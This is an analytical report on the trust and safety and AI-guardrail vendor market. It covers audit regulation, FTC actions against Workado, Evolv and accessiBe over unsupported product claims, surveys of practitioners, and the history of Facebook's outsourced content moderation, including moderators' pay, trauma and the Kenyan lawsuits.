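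A small platform could find the standard useful as a checklist of things it hasn't considered. But a company can have a mature process for reviewing a filter that works poorly, and the standard doesn't specify what detection rate a buyer should expect. The standard may also spread the large platforms' methods to smaller companies, much as former employees did.

The people who apply these standards don't need a licence. Shulruff and Menking point out that trust and safety work requires no formal education or training. An accountant who signs false accounts can lose the right to practise, but a careless red-teamer risks losing only the customers who find out.

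In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires social media and search services to assess the risks of their features, including many chatbots, and to take proportionate steps against those risks. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, considered in 2024 whether to recommend red teaming as one of those steps. It decided not to because there was no industry standard and no agreement on the skills a team needs or what a test should lead to. It left open adding red teaming to its codes of practice later, which would quickly give vendors a large new market.

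*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes another British tool, the "skilled person" report, which helps Ofcom investigate a service. Ofcom can appoint the expert itself or require the service to hire one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The service pays either way. These reports are much closer to the Gujarat remedy than the DSA's audits, because a platform can't replace a strict expert with a friendlier one. But Ofcom orders them only when it needs them, so they can't substitute for regular checks.

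The British government also wants to build a profession of AI assurance, its term for testing and auditing whether AI systems can be trusted. In *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually a certification or registration scheme for assurance professionals. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with people makes sense while technical standards are immature, but a certificate of competence wouldn't show that an assessor is independent of the client. The government also promotes assurance as a growth industry, as it did with "safety tech", so its demand forecasts deserve the same caution.

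### Three sellers whose evidence fell short

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, including claims a company makes without good evidence. None of the three companies below sells a chatbot guardrail, but as with guardrails, buyers found it hard to measure how well their products worked.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model only on academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing copy, and that the tool was about 53% accurate in tests on non-academic text.

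The comparison to a coin toss may not be quite right. FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says that the 53% applied to AI-generated text. If the test contained no human writing, 53% is a detection rate, and a tool that detected 53% of AI text while almost never flagging human writing would be far better than a coin toss. Either way, the test does not support the 98% figure.

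The FTC finalized its order against Workado in 2025. Workado can't make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence. Within a day of making a claim, it must post a description of the evidence on its website. This posting requirement would be very useful to guardrail buyers if it applied to every vendor. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, and the order lasts 20 years.

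Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners to stadiums, hospitals and schools. According to the FTC, it claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half of the students without weapons set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 every morning, and the savings on staff would disappear. Evolv had advertised scanners that avoided both missed weapons and false alarms, but reducing one tends to increase the other, as with the filters in the worked example.

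The second charge against Evolv concerned a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago found that a fuller version of the report gave a detection rate of only 58% for knives. This is the clearest example here of a client shaping an assessor's public report, and it suggests that a vendor who calls a test "independent" should have to disclose who designed the test and who edited the report.

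A federal court entered the order on December 5, 2024. Evolv didn't admit the allegations and paid no fine, but it can't make claims about detection, false alarms or test results without proper evidence. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, though they got no refund of past payments. Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers stayed and four bought more scanners. Those schools may have stayed because they were satisfied, which fits Evolv's account, or because they had nothing ready to replace the scanners, which fits the argument that buyers of safety products find it hard to leave.

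accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in that uses AI to make websites usable by people with disabilities. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement promising any business compliance with disability law and with the international accessibility guidelines (WCAG) in 48 hours, for $490 a year. The complaint alleged that accessWidget sometimes failed on basics such as menus, headings and images. The FTC also accused accessiBe of passing off articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers.

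accessiBe had to pay $1 million. If each of the 100,000 websites it claims to serve paid $490, that would be about a week's revenue. The more useful part for buyers may be a record-keeping rule. Under FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated April 21, 2025, accessiBe must keep the tests and complaints that contradict its claims as well as those that support them.

In *Our response to the FTC settlement*, accessiBe disputes the allegations, says they rest largely on information from 2019 to 2022, and questions the FTC's test methods. Its page now describes the product as "supporting" compliance, a much weaker promise than the one in the advertisement. The company also states that no customer has lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support their website's accessibility. Fredrikson writes that scores of accessiBe's customers have been sued. Both statements can be true, since companies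 often settle such cases.

Buying a product doesn't remove the buyer's legal duty. Accessibility.com's *Accessibility Tool Procurement* (2026) describes a small dermatology practice in New York that paid $490 for an accessibility subscription, renewed it, and in 2024 filed a class action saying it had relied on the vendor's promises. The courts will decide whether the vendor misled it. Meanwhile, the practice is responsible for its own website, just as a pharmacy is responsible for a weak guardrail it bought.

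### How far the FTC's standard reaches

All three orders still appear to be in force. They are probably fairly secure, even though the Trump administration told the FTC in 2025 to review its existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. Ferguson, who became chair in 2025, supported the Evolv order in full, and the Workado and accessiBe orders passed 3–0 that year. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) uses Workado as an example of the deception cases the FTC still brings.

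In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC now says that the mere possibility of misuse doesn't make a tool illegal. Deployers therefore face less pressure from the FTC to buy protection against misuse, but vendors must still be able to support their claims about that protection.

A vendor can also stay within these limits by promising very little. The FTC can punish a false claim of 98%, but a claim that a poor filter "helps reduce risk" is much harder to challenge. Both the Evolv and accessiBe orders define good evidence as objective work by qualified people, using methods "generally accepted in the profession". Guardrail testing has few such methods. Automated judges give different verdicts on the same answers, and false positive rates change with the user population. A vendor could probably find a respectable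 expert to defend almost any test that it hadn't fabricated.

### A floor, or a market for paperwork

Supporters of these rules can point out that users of large platforms in Europe now get a reason when a platform removes their post, and a way to appeal. FTI's report on X also shows that a compulsory audit can produce findings the client won't like. Outsiders can criticise the dull audits only because the DSA makes them public.

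A sceptic would say that companies learn to produce documents and auditors check that the documents exist. A small platform with €500,000 to spend on safety may give €100,000 of it to consultants, leaving less for reviewers. The first DSA reports fit the sceptic's description fairly well, though auditors may become more demanding as regulators and researchers object to their work.

The evidence so far supports the first reading on users' rights and honest advertising, and the second on whether a product prevents harm. Almost none of these rules require anyone to measure missed harm. The AI Act's duty to test high-risk systems against thresholds chosen in advance would come closest, but the EU has postponed it.

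Vendors gain from stricter rules, and Shulruff and colleagues expect them to have a growing influence on those rules. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* argues that the DSA and the Online Safety Act laid the foundations of an auditing industry, which now has its own reasons to defend audits.

Rules that vendors profit from can still be good rules. Smoke alarm makers profit from building codes that require alarms, and the alarms still save lives. Lawmakers can ask whether a proposed rule rewards a better product or any product at all. A rule requiring every chatbot to have a guardrail would help the vendor of the filter that caught 18% of harmful prompts in BELLS-O about as much as the vendor of the one that caught 95%. If deployers had to publish detection and false positive rates from a blind sample of their own traffic, weak filters would lose customers. Vendors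 with good filters should prefer the second rule, so a vendor's position on measurement is more informative than its general support for regulation.

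## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Companies rarely explain publicly why they chose one filter over another, but trust and safety workers will often talk to researchers, sometimes anonymously. Several groups have interviewed or surveyed these workers since 2022. Most participants knew large consumer platforms best, so their answers are more informative about social networks than about other businesses that use AI, such as a pharmacy with a chatbot.

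### Build or buy

The closest thing to a survey of buyers is DSIT's 2024 report *Technology and Trust and Safety*, for which the consultancy Deloitte held one-hour interviews with 26 trust and safety leaders at companies covered by Britain's Online Safety Act. It found that 83% of large platforms, or five out of six, preferred to build their own tools. Even if the six had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%. Four of the six medium-sized companies also preferred to build, while 58% of the 14 small ones chose to work with outside suppliers.

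The leaders gave two main reasons for building their own tools instead of buying them. First, a vendor's software has to connect to the platform's systems, and that could leak users' information or trade secrets. Second, most products needed expensive tailoring, and one leader said that off-the-shelf tools get harder to integrate as a platform grows. Neither reason concerns how much harm a product catches. Perhaps large platforms assume their own filters are better, or have no good way to compare them with vendors' products.

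All the platforms used outside firms for human content moderation, which they outsourced more than any other function. One large platform had three times as many outsourced staff as internal staff because it needed reviewers who knew local languages and cultures.

DSIT commissioned the research partly to help British safety technology companies sell more, and this seems to have affected how it read the answers. Deloitte asked the leaders how much of each kind of work they would outsource, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). No group's average was above 3 for any kind of work, yet DSIT reports "a willingness across all categories". It does warn that 26 interviews can't represent the whole field. The figures also predate the latest AI models, which have changed what a company can build for itself.

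Businesses that build AI applications seem to want better tests more than better products. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, about the state of AI safety in 2024. About half of the 110 responses came from large businesses. Respondents most often asked for better safety evaluations, followed by automated red teaming and better guardrails. Spisak and colleagues conclude that members still don't trust the current benchmarks. Members could want better tests without distrusting the existing ones, but independent tests published since then have given buyers good reasons for distrust.

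Meta and IBM, which led the group that ran the survey, both make guardrails. They would benefit from demand for better guardrails but could be embarrassed by demand for better tests, so their influence probably doesn't explain the top answer. Members said they learned about AI safety mainly from their own teams and from NIST, and only some relied on vendors. Two-thirds had never seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy, which may mean that they chose their projects sensibly or that they had nobody who could recognise the risk.

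### Old habits and new suppliers

The Trust and Safety Foundation, TSPA's sister charity, has collected the longest set of interviews about how the field developed. Researchers interviewed 47 current or former professionals between June 2023 and July 2024, finding them at industry events and through other interviewees (Shulruff and Menking). Almost three-quarters had at least ten years' experience, and most were or had been managers or directors. Only three reported a role at a vendor or outsourcing firm, so the interviews mostly reflect the client's perspective.

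One professional quoted by Shulruff and colleagues described what economists call path dependence, in which early decisions make some later options much easier than others. The first large platforms worked out ways to expand and outsource the work, this person said, and other companies still find it "operationally difficult to stray from that kind of path". The example was PhotoDNA, a child safety tool that recognises copies of known abuse images by a digital fingerprint. It set a precedent for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which platforms share fingerprints of terrorist material.

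Fingerprints work well against files that people copy and repost, but they are of little use against harmful chatbot conversations because the text is new each time.

Departing employees probably helped spread these methods. Shulruff and colleagues cite an analysis of job postings from August 2021 to May 2023, which found that hiring had shifted from large, established companies to newer ones. This fits the interviewees' account, although job postings can't show whether new employees brought their old employers' methods with them.

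The evidence that clients get locked in to a vendor is thinner. The professional who spoke of paths was talking about inherited practices. Shulruff and colleagues warn that a client may find it too costly to leave a vendor, but they reason from how the products work and don't quote anyone who tried to switch and failed. Their argument is sensible, but it is still an informed prediction rather than a documented pattern.

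Practitioners also praise vendors' review tools. Platforms long neglected the software their own moderators used, which was often badly designed and unstable, with no engineers to maintain it. Vendors now sell better tools with proper support, and many people interviewed for the history project were encouraged that a young company can have such tools from the start.

One professional, whom Shulruff and Menking call Josh, described dealing with the execution videos that Islamic State released around 2014 and 2015. Josh's team removed the videos one at a time while users kept uploading new copies. The team then asked the company's engineers for a tool that would find every matching copy, so that staff could remove them in bulk. The people who had seen the failure could talk directly to the people who could change the product, and a company that uses a vendor could lose that direct contact.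 It can still ask the vendor for a new feature, but its request may have to wait behind those of other customers.

Others in the same project said that vendors, automation and regulation were together reducing their teams' autonomy and leaving less room for creative solutions. Because they named all three causes together, it is unclear from the interviews how much vendors contributed.

### The distance between clients and moderators

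*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six online workshops with 33 people from platforms, academia and civil society groups. Participants listed the main obstacles to good moderation, chose the most important, mapped how the work is done and then redesigned it without budget limits. The workshops took place in June and July 2022, before the largest layoffs. Blackwell, who has worked at Meta and Twitter, first approached people she already knew in the industry, because they could lose their jobs for speaking to a researcher. This may have made participants franker, but it may also have produced a group whose members agreed with one another more than people in the field generally do.

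Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that working with outsourcing sites was gruelling and essential, but that Facebook's performance reviews rewarded flashy new features instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured tasks therefore seems to apply inside the client as well, since the client can employ people to check its suppliers but give them little reason to do it.

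Clients also struggle to hear from moderators. A data scientist at Google said contractors sit apart from the rest of the company, which has little idea what they do. Sarah T. Roberts, a professor who had also worked at Twitter, described visits to outsourcing sites where employees didn't seem free to speak, perhaps because of pressure from their managers. Each moderator also saw so little of the work that some might not understand questions from the people building their tools.

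A written policy never quite matches the steps that moderators follow, which one researcher in the workshops called a gap between "policy and protocol". Moderators are the first to notice when those steps produce a bad decision. If they can't report it, the client may keep paying for decisions that its own policy staff would reject.

Companies that keep the work in-house can lose knowledge too. A former Meta researcher told Blackwell that many people on some of Facebook's safety teams left within a year. Staff at an outsourcing firm with low turnover could easily know more about a client's past failures than the client's own employees do.

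Staff and buyers disagreed most sharply over how skilled moderation is. Roberts would start by ending outsourcing and paying a wage that reflects a "very high" level of skill. A trust and safety leader in the DSIT interviews said outsourcing was typical as the field becomes "a more commoditised work function". Both could be right about different tasks, since removing spam takes less judgement than deciding whether a threat is a joke. But a company that treats all moderation as a commodity will probably write a contract that measures speed. Jan Smole, formerly a process manager at TikTok, said moderators under pressure to work fast cut corners to meet their targets, which leads to mistakes.

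Blackwell acknowledges that the workshops did not include the more precarious workers. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) is one of the few recent reports to start with such workers. It draws on eleven of them, identified by pseudonyms for their safety. Some have direct contact with users at risk of suicide, so they may know things about failures that no manager in the other studies could.

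### Safety as a compliance task

Several of Blackwell's participants thought that companies moderate mainly to stay out of trouble. Casey Fiesler, a professor and volunteer moderator, suggested that platforms should instead ask, "Are we actually hurting people?" People inside the companies said similar things. A safety manager at Discord described often hearing from colleagues that they only cared about numbers.

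Many practitioners now blame regulators for turning trust and safety into a compliance function. Techdirt reports that people at TrustCon kept bringing up an article by Daphne Keller about this. However, Blackwell held the workshops before the DSA came into force, so that law can't be the original cause. It may have strengthened a habit that companies already had. The AI Alliance's members gave similar reasons for caring about safety, with legal concerns first, regulation second and customer satisfaction third.

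DSIT found some signs that safety teams were gaining influence. About 65% said they took part in discussions of a new product at the idea stage. But being consulted gives a team much less power than being able to stop a launch, and leaders at the large platforms said they regularly needed senior executives' approval for their decisions.

Researchers disagree about what trust and safety staff are trying to do. Shulruff and Menking found that protecting users was by far the most common motive. They cite earlier work by Denyer Willis, who concluded that trust and safety professionals mainly protect their employers. Denyer Willis conducted 64 interviews and also observed a group drawn from several companies. The observation is useful because people tend to describe their own motives generously, but the two aims overlap whenever a harm to users would embarrass the company.

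For *The end of trust and safety?*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from gaming, marketplace and AI companies, who described layoffs, reorganised teams and narrower responsibilities. Moran and colleagues attribute much of this to political pressure and executives' changing priorities.

In *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, Jackson (2025) quotes some of these interviews. One person suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Another insisted that safety work makes money, because advertisers don't want to appear beside white supremacist posts. Jackson is doubtful and points out that Meta's share price reached a record after it relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025. Many things affect a share price, including hopes for AI, so this shows only that investors didn't visibly punish Meta for the change.

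Jackson also objects to the vendors' usual pitch. Better tools can help a small company that lacks staff, but not one that doesn't want to act. Meta gains nothing from a filter that recognises hate speech if its own rules allow that speech.

### What specialists expect from generative AI

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which held the workshops in its offices between March 2024 and January 2025. The participants expected generative AI to help attackers first and defenders later.

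These practitioners were more concrete about the present than about the future. One child safety specialist said the number of reports to assess was sometimes growing by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed flat. Another feared attackers would move to a new kind of image generator, forcing developers to rebuild the tools that detect AI-made abuse images.

The optimism about defenders warrants more caution. The organisers devoted one session to how attackers might use AI. In another, they asked everyone to write an optimistic story, set two years in the future, in which AI reduces harm in their field. A group that has done both exercises is quite likely to conclude that AI helps both sides. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have influenced the answers, but think that open discussion and the specialists' existing opinions counteracted this. Two years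 have now passed for most of the groups, so researchers could ask the same people which parts of their stories came true.

### What opinions cannot settle

The layoffs make all the later interviews harder to interpret. All but two of the 47 people in the history project still worked in technology. If companies dismissed their most outspoken critics first, and those people left the industry, the sample underrepresents criticism of the companies. But people who had recently lost a job may have judged the companies too harshly. Few vendors were interviewed apart from the founders Wright spoke to, so most of what vendors say about their clients comes from their own marketing.

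The larger problem is that none of these researchers measured whether users were safer. They could have asked companies how long they took to fix serious failures before and after hiring a vendor, or what share of harmful posts each arrangement missed, but few companies would hand over such records. Matthew Katsaros, who had done research inside Facebook and Twitter, told Blackwell's workshop that Facebook had spent billions on moderation and employed tens of thousands of people, and that he still didn't know whether the problem had got better. Interviewing more people with his experience wouldn't answer that question.

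## Outsourced content moderation from the 2000s to 2025

Facebook's outsourcing of content review is the best documented of any company's. Facebook first used its own employees, then turned to outside firms around 2010 and kept using them through scandals, lawsuits and several changes of contractor. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) gives the fullest account of the first decade.

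Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interviewed Facebook executives and former moderators. Facebook wouldn't let Barrett visit a moderation site or say what share of its reviewers worked for contractors. The moderators interviewed had therefore all left the job, and some were suing, so their accounts may describe the worse sites.

### From 12 employees to 15,000 reviewers

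Dave Willner joined Facebook in 2008 and soon became one of 12 employees who removed posts using a single page of rules. Most users and most moderators were American students or recent graduates, so the moderators generally understood the posts they reviewed. Willner later led the effort to expand the page into a 15,000-word document that people without legal training could apply consistently.

By 2010 Facebook's team couldn't keep up with users' reports. Willner recalls that there was little debate about outsourcing the work because it was cheaper and more flexible. From then on, Facebook grew its review workforce mainly through contractors.

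| Year | Users | Reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 100 million | 12 | 8.3 million |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2016 | 1.7 billion | 4,500 | 378,000 |
| 2020 | 2.5 billion | 15,000 (including Instagram) | 167,000 |

Facebook had about 50 times as many reviewers per user in 2020 as it had in 2009. The job had also become much harder, with over 100 languages and far more violent material, so the higher ratio doesn't show that users were safer. But it is evidence against the idea that Facebook started with enough reviewers and then let staffing decline.

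### From a flagged post to a reviewer's score

In 2020, Facebook's policy team of more than 100 employees wrote the public rules and the more detailed internal guidelines. Users and AI systems flagged over three million items a day. AI screening had spread in the mid-2010s. Just Security notes that it worked well on terrorist incitement but made mistakes on other kinds of content, so people still had to judge posts whose meaning depended on context. Software sent these posts to queues at more than 20 sites, where firms such as Accenture, Genpact and CPL Resources managed the reviewers.

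Christopher Gray joined CPL, a Facebook contractor, in Dublin in 2017. After eight days of training, mostly slides, he began deciding whether to ignore each item, delete it or cover it with a warning. He says his team leaders expected a decision every 30 to 60 seconds, or 600 to 800 in a shift. Facebook says its contractors don't enforce quotas.

Quality auditors at the site then rechecked some of each reviewer's decisions. Facebook generally set a target of 98% accuracy. A reviewer who correctly removed a post could still lose a point by choosing the wrong reason from a long menu. Reviewers could dispute these marks, and called doing so "getting your points back". Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, Florida, estimates that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned.

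Disputes on that scale make the score hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor checks 100 decisions and marks six as wrong, for a score of 94%. If the reviewer gets four of the six overturned, the score rises to 98% and meets the target, although the reviewer's decisions have not changed. The auditor may have been wrong four times, or may have given in to a persistent colleague. Gray lost one such dispute over a picture of an apparently lifeless baby under an adult's foot. He had deleted it as a violent death, but the auditor saw no proof that the baby was dead, and the picture went back up.

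Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. If people reviewed all three million items a day, that would mean at least 300,000 daily mistakes, compared with 60,000 at the target of 98% accuracy. Both rates could be correct, because the contractor's score measures agreement with an auditor at the same site, and Zuckerberg was presumably referring to some other check. Contractors could therefore have met their targets while making five times as many mistakes as those targets implied.

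### What reviewers knew and product teams didn't

Valera Zaicev reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL. He spent his first year in Facebook's Dublin building, where he had to complete 60 to 80 items a day, which allowed six to eight minutes for each. Every day he met Facebook employees who specialised in the region, and he says they guided and taught him.

CPL then moved Zaicev to its own building about two miles away, and his target rose to 350 items, or about 82 seconds each. His new team leaders didn't know the region's slurs, political tensions or terrorist groups. He says the quality of decisions fell and that reviewers under this pressure tended to leave up posts they should perhaps have removed.

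Barrett treats this as an indication of what direct employment would be like. But CPL employed Zaicev in both buildings, so his story is about workload and access to experts, which changed at the same time. It suggests that a contractor's reviewers can do careful work if the client gives them time and lets them talk to its specialists. It also suggests that a client can easily remove both, since Facebook's experts were unlikely to run into reviewers who worked two miles away.

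Reviewers also learned how abusive material spreads, but had few ways to pass that knowledge on. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, often had to remove copies of the same images, some of which users had uploaded hundreds or thousands of times. Revealing Reality's *Cleaning up in the attention economy* (2022) likewise describes videos returning from a different user, on another platform or with new tags. It also found that accounts of online harm had largely left out moderators' views of how that harm happens. An engineer could use what reviewers know to stop the next copy, as Josh's team did with the execution videos, but reviewers can't convey it by pressing "delete" and choosing a reason.

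Facebook's product staff built tools for reviewers, including options to blur an image, turn it grey or mute the sound. These tools make disturbing videos less of a strain to watch without reducing their number.

### Pay and health

Pay varied greatly between sites, as these reports from Barrett and TIME's *Meta Accused of Human Trafficking and Union Busting in Kenya* show.

| Site | Contractor | Reported pay |
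|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 2017 | CPL | €12.98 an hour (about $14) |
| Tampa, 2017–2019 | Cognizant | About $16 an hour |
| Hyderabad, 2019 | Not named | From about $3,300 a year |
| Nairobi, before 2022 | Sama | As low as $1.50 an hour |

The Hyderabad salary comes to about $1.65 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. In 2020, Facebook promised that reviewers employed by its contractors in American cities would get at least $18 to $22 an hour. It was still considering whether to pay for raises elsewhere.

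The contractors knew the work could make people ill. In late 2019 and early 2020, Accenture asked moderators at Facebook and YouTube sites to sign a statement that the content could lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that the site's "wellness coach" couldn't diagnose or treat mental illness. Accenture says nobody suffered consequences for refusing to sign. Google scientists also acknowledged in a 2019 study that long exposure to such material can seriously damage health.

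None of this establishes how common illness is among moderators. Gray and Burke say doctors diagnosed them with PTSD, and Jeudy reports a similar diagnosis, but moderators who sue or talk to researchers are more likely than others to have been harmed. Barrett asked platforms to sponsor independent health research because even the platforms didn't know the precise risks.

Barrett also says that outsourcing doesn't cause the trauma, which comes from the material and could affect employees just as badly. Techdirt's *Before Demanding Internet Companies 'Hire More Moderators'* makes the same distinction and adds that platforms could demand much better conditions from the companies they hire. Employees and contract workers did receive different care. Employees at Facebook's headquarters had free therapy and psychiatry on site, and all full-time employees had insurance that covered mental health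 treatment. According to Gray's lawsuit, CPL's insurance excluded such treatment.

Contractors and their workers give sharply different accounts of the care workers received. Cognizant says it had counsellors on site 12 hours a day, every day. Jeudy, a moderator, had to watch and remove copies of the video of the 2019 massacre at two New Zealand mosques, and says no counsellor was there afterwards.

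### The settlement and Cognizant's exit

American moderators sued Facebook in California in 2018. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. More than 10,000 current and former moderators could each claim $1,000 for medical screening, and up to $50,000 with evidence of serious harm. Facebook also agreed to make contractors offer more coaching from licensed professionals.

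The settlement averaged at most $5,200 a person before lawyers' fees. It equaled about one day of Facebook's 2019 profit, so it would have done little by itself to make outsourcing look expensive. But Facebook paid for harm to other companies' employees, so contracting out the work didn't fully protect it from the cost.

Cognizant, which ran sites in Tampa and Phoenix, had already decided to leave content moderation. In 2019 the technology magazine The Verge published three reports on harsh conditions at American sites, where, among other incidents, an auditor in Phoenix brought a gun to work after colleagues threatened him. That October Cognizant announced that moderation no longer fitted its "strategic vision". It didn't blame the coverage, though the timing suggests a connection.

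Facebook said it would make up the lost capacity by expanding a Texas site run by another firm. A large platform could evidently replace a major contractor, but replacing the reviewers' experience would have been harder unless many of them moved with the contract. Few Florida moderators would probably have moved to Texas for $16 an hour.

### Countries with too few reviewers

Barrett's most serious charge is that Facebook expanded into countries where it had too few people who understood the language.

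In Myanmar, the army and allied Buddhist groups drove out more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims and killed as many as 10,000. United Nations investigators said in 2018 that Facebook had played a "determining role". During the killings, only a few of Facebook's moderators spoke Burmese, and they worked for a contractor outside the country. Local groups had warned Facebook, but it responded slowly.

Facebook's remedy complicates the case against outsourcing. The company arranged for more than 100 Burmese-speaking moderators, who also worked for contractors, and built software to detect hate speech in Burmese. Barrett calls the extra moderators a step in the right direction. If they helped, the original problem was probably that Facebook had paid for far too little moderation.

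In other countries, a shortage of reviewers was only part of the problem. Before riots in Sri Lanka in 2018, activists reported posts calling for the murder of Muslims and were told that the posts didn't break Facebook's rules. In the Indian state of Assam, the campaign group Avaaz reported 213 of the clearest examples of hate speech it had found, and Facebook removed 96. People outside Facebook had already found these posts, so the failures must have come from how Facebook or its contractors handled the reports.

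Facebook's own priorities also affected moderation in Ethiopia. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its user engagement metrics. Local partners who reported posts complained that Facebook's staff were complacent. Reviewers in Nairobi could not have overruled a decision like that, even with better pay or a different employer.

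### Sama in Nairobi

Sama, an American company with a large office in Nairobi, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. For *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed moderators who described PTSD, depression and insomnia. Moderators who know a place well make better decisions about content from it, but they are more likely to see people they know. One of those interviewed, a former science lecturer, recognised friends in the material within weeks of starting.

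Sama dismissed the moderator Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he organised more than 100 colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union busting. Both companies have defended their record.

In January 2023 Sama said it would stop reviewing content. Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa* reports that Sama planned to cut about 200 jobs, or 3% of its staff, and keep labelling data for Meta. Meta promised that the change would not affect its ability to review content.

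The dismissed moderators claim that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. No court has established this. If it is true, Meta deliberately gave up reviewers who already knew its rules and the region. One of the dismissed moderators wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Who Can Stop US Tech Companies From Exploiting African Labor* that the group had scattered across Africa.

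Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators, but it lost that argument on appeal in September 2024. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that about 185 moderators could proceed with a claim for $1.6 billion. However, the appeal judges refused to keep the dismissals suspended and the salaries paid until the case ended, as The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* notes.

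The Nairobi office also exposed Meta to a lawsuit unrelated to employment. In December 2022, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal institute sued Meta, alleging that it had amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Gunmen had killed one plaintiff's father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. The High Court accepted the case because a Nairobi centre was reviewing Facebook's content when the plaintiffs filed it. The case was due back in court on November 12, 2026, for argument over new evidence.

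Kenya's government has meanwhile moved to protect the industry. A bill introduced in the Senate in November 2024 makes outsourcing companies liable for their workers' claims, even when another company benefits from the work. The next month President William Ruto told Sama's representatives that the law had changed and nobody could take them to court again, but parliament didn't approve the amendments until August 2026. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) concludes that the amendments in effect free Meta and other clients from liability rather than helping Sama. Tech workers had already challenged the bill in the High Court in 2025 (Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*).

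Under such a law, a client would have less reason to check how its contractor treats reviewers, and an injured reviewer could recover only what the contractor could pay. Courts would have to decide whether the law can affect claims about work done years earlier. The dispute over the Sama moderators was still open in November 2026, when the campaign group The Oversight Lab called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026).

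### What the platforms gained

Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president who oversaw the contractors in 2020, told Barrett that the company used them because they could hire speakers of dozens of languages, staff the work day and night, and move people quickly when reports surged, as they did during unrest in Hong Kong and Iran. Chandra also compared moderation to the accounting work that most large companies contract out.

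Facebook's reviewer workforce grew quickly, from 4,500 in 2016 to 15,000 in 2020. Together, its reviewers understood more than 50 languages, but about half of the languages Facebook supported still had no reviewer who could read them.

Barrett answers that Facebook could employ people in all those countries itself. That would cover the same languages and time zones, since where reviewers work and who employs them are separate choices. But it would give Facebook less flexibility, which was part of the appeal of outsourcing, because a company can end a contract much more easily than it can dismiss thousands of employees.

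The same flexibility means a platform can lose a whole group of experienced reviewers at once. When Meta's contract with Telus in Barcelona ended in 2025, 2,062 people lost their jobs. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a union is trying to reverse the dismissals, alleging that they were retaliation for legal action over pay that more than half of the workers had started. Sama cut another 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after losing further Meta work in 2026.

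Chandra said that many contractors' sites were better than Facebook's own offices, that reviewers were proud of their work and that few left. Facebook declined to say how many left or to discuss the results of the audits it had commissioned of its contractors, and it released nothing that would let outsiders check whether Chandra was right.

### How much outsourcing was to blame

Barrett recommended that Facebook make its moderators employees, double their number to 30,000 and give them proper medical care. Facebook would probably have moderated better if it had done all three, but only making the moderators employees required it to stop outsourcing.

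Clients can use contracts to require better care for moderators. In 2019 Facebook told its contractors to offer counselling during all working hours and a 24-hour helpline. YouTube told Digital Trends that its moderators weren't allowed to review content for more than five hours a day. Such terms only help if the client enforces them, and the moderators' accounts suggest that enforcement was often poor.

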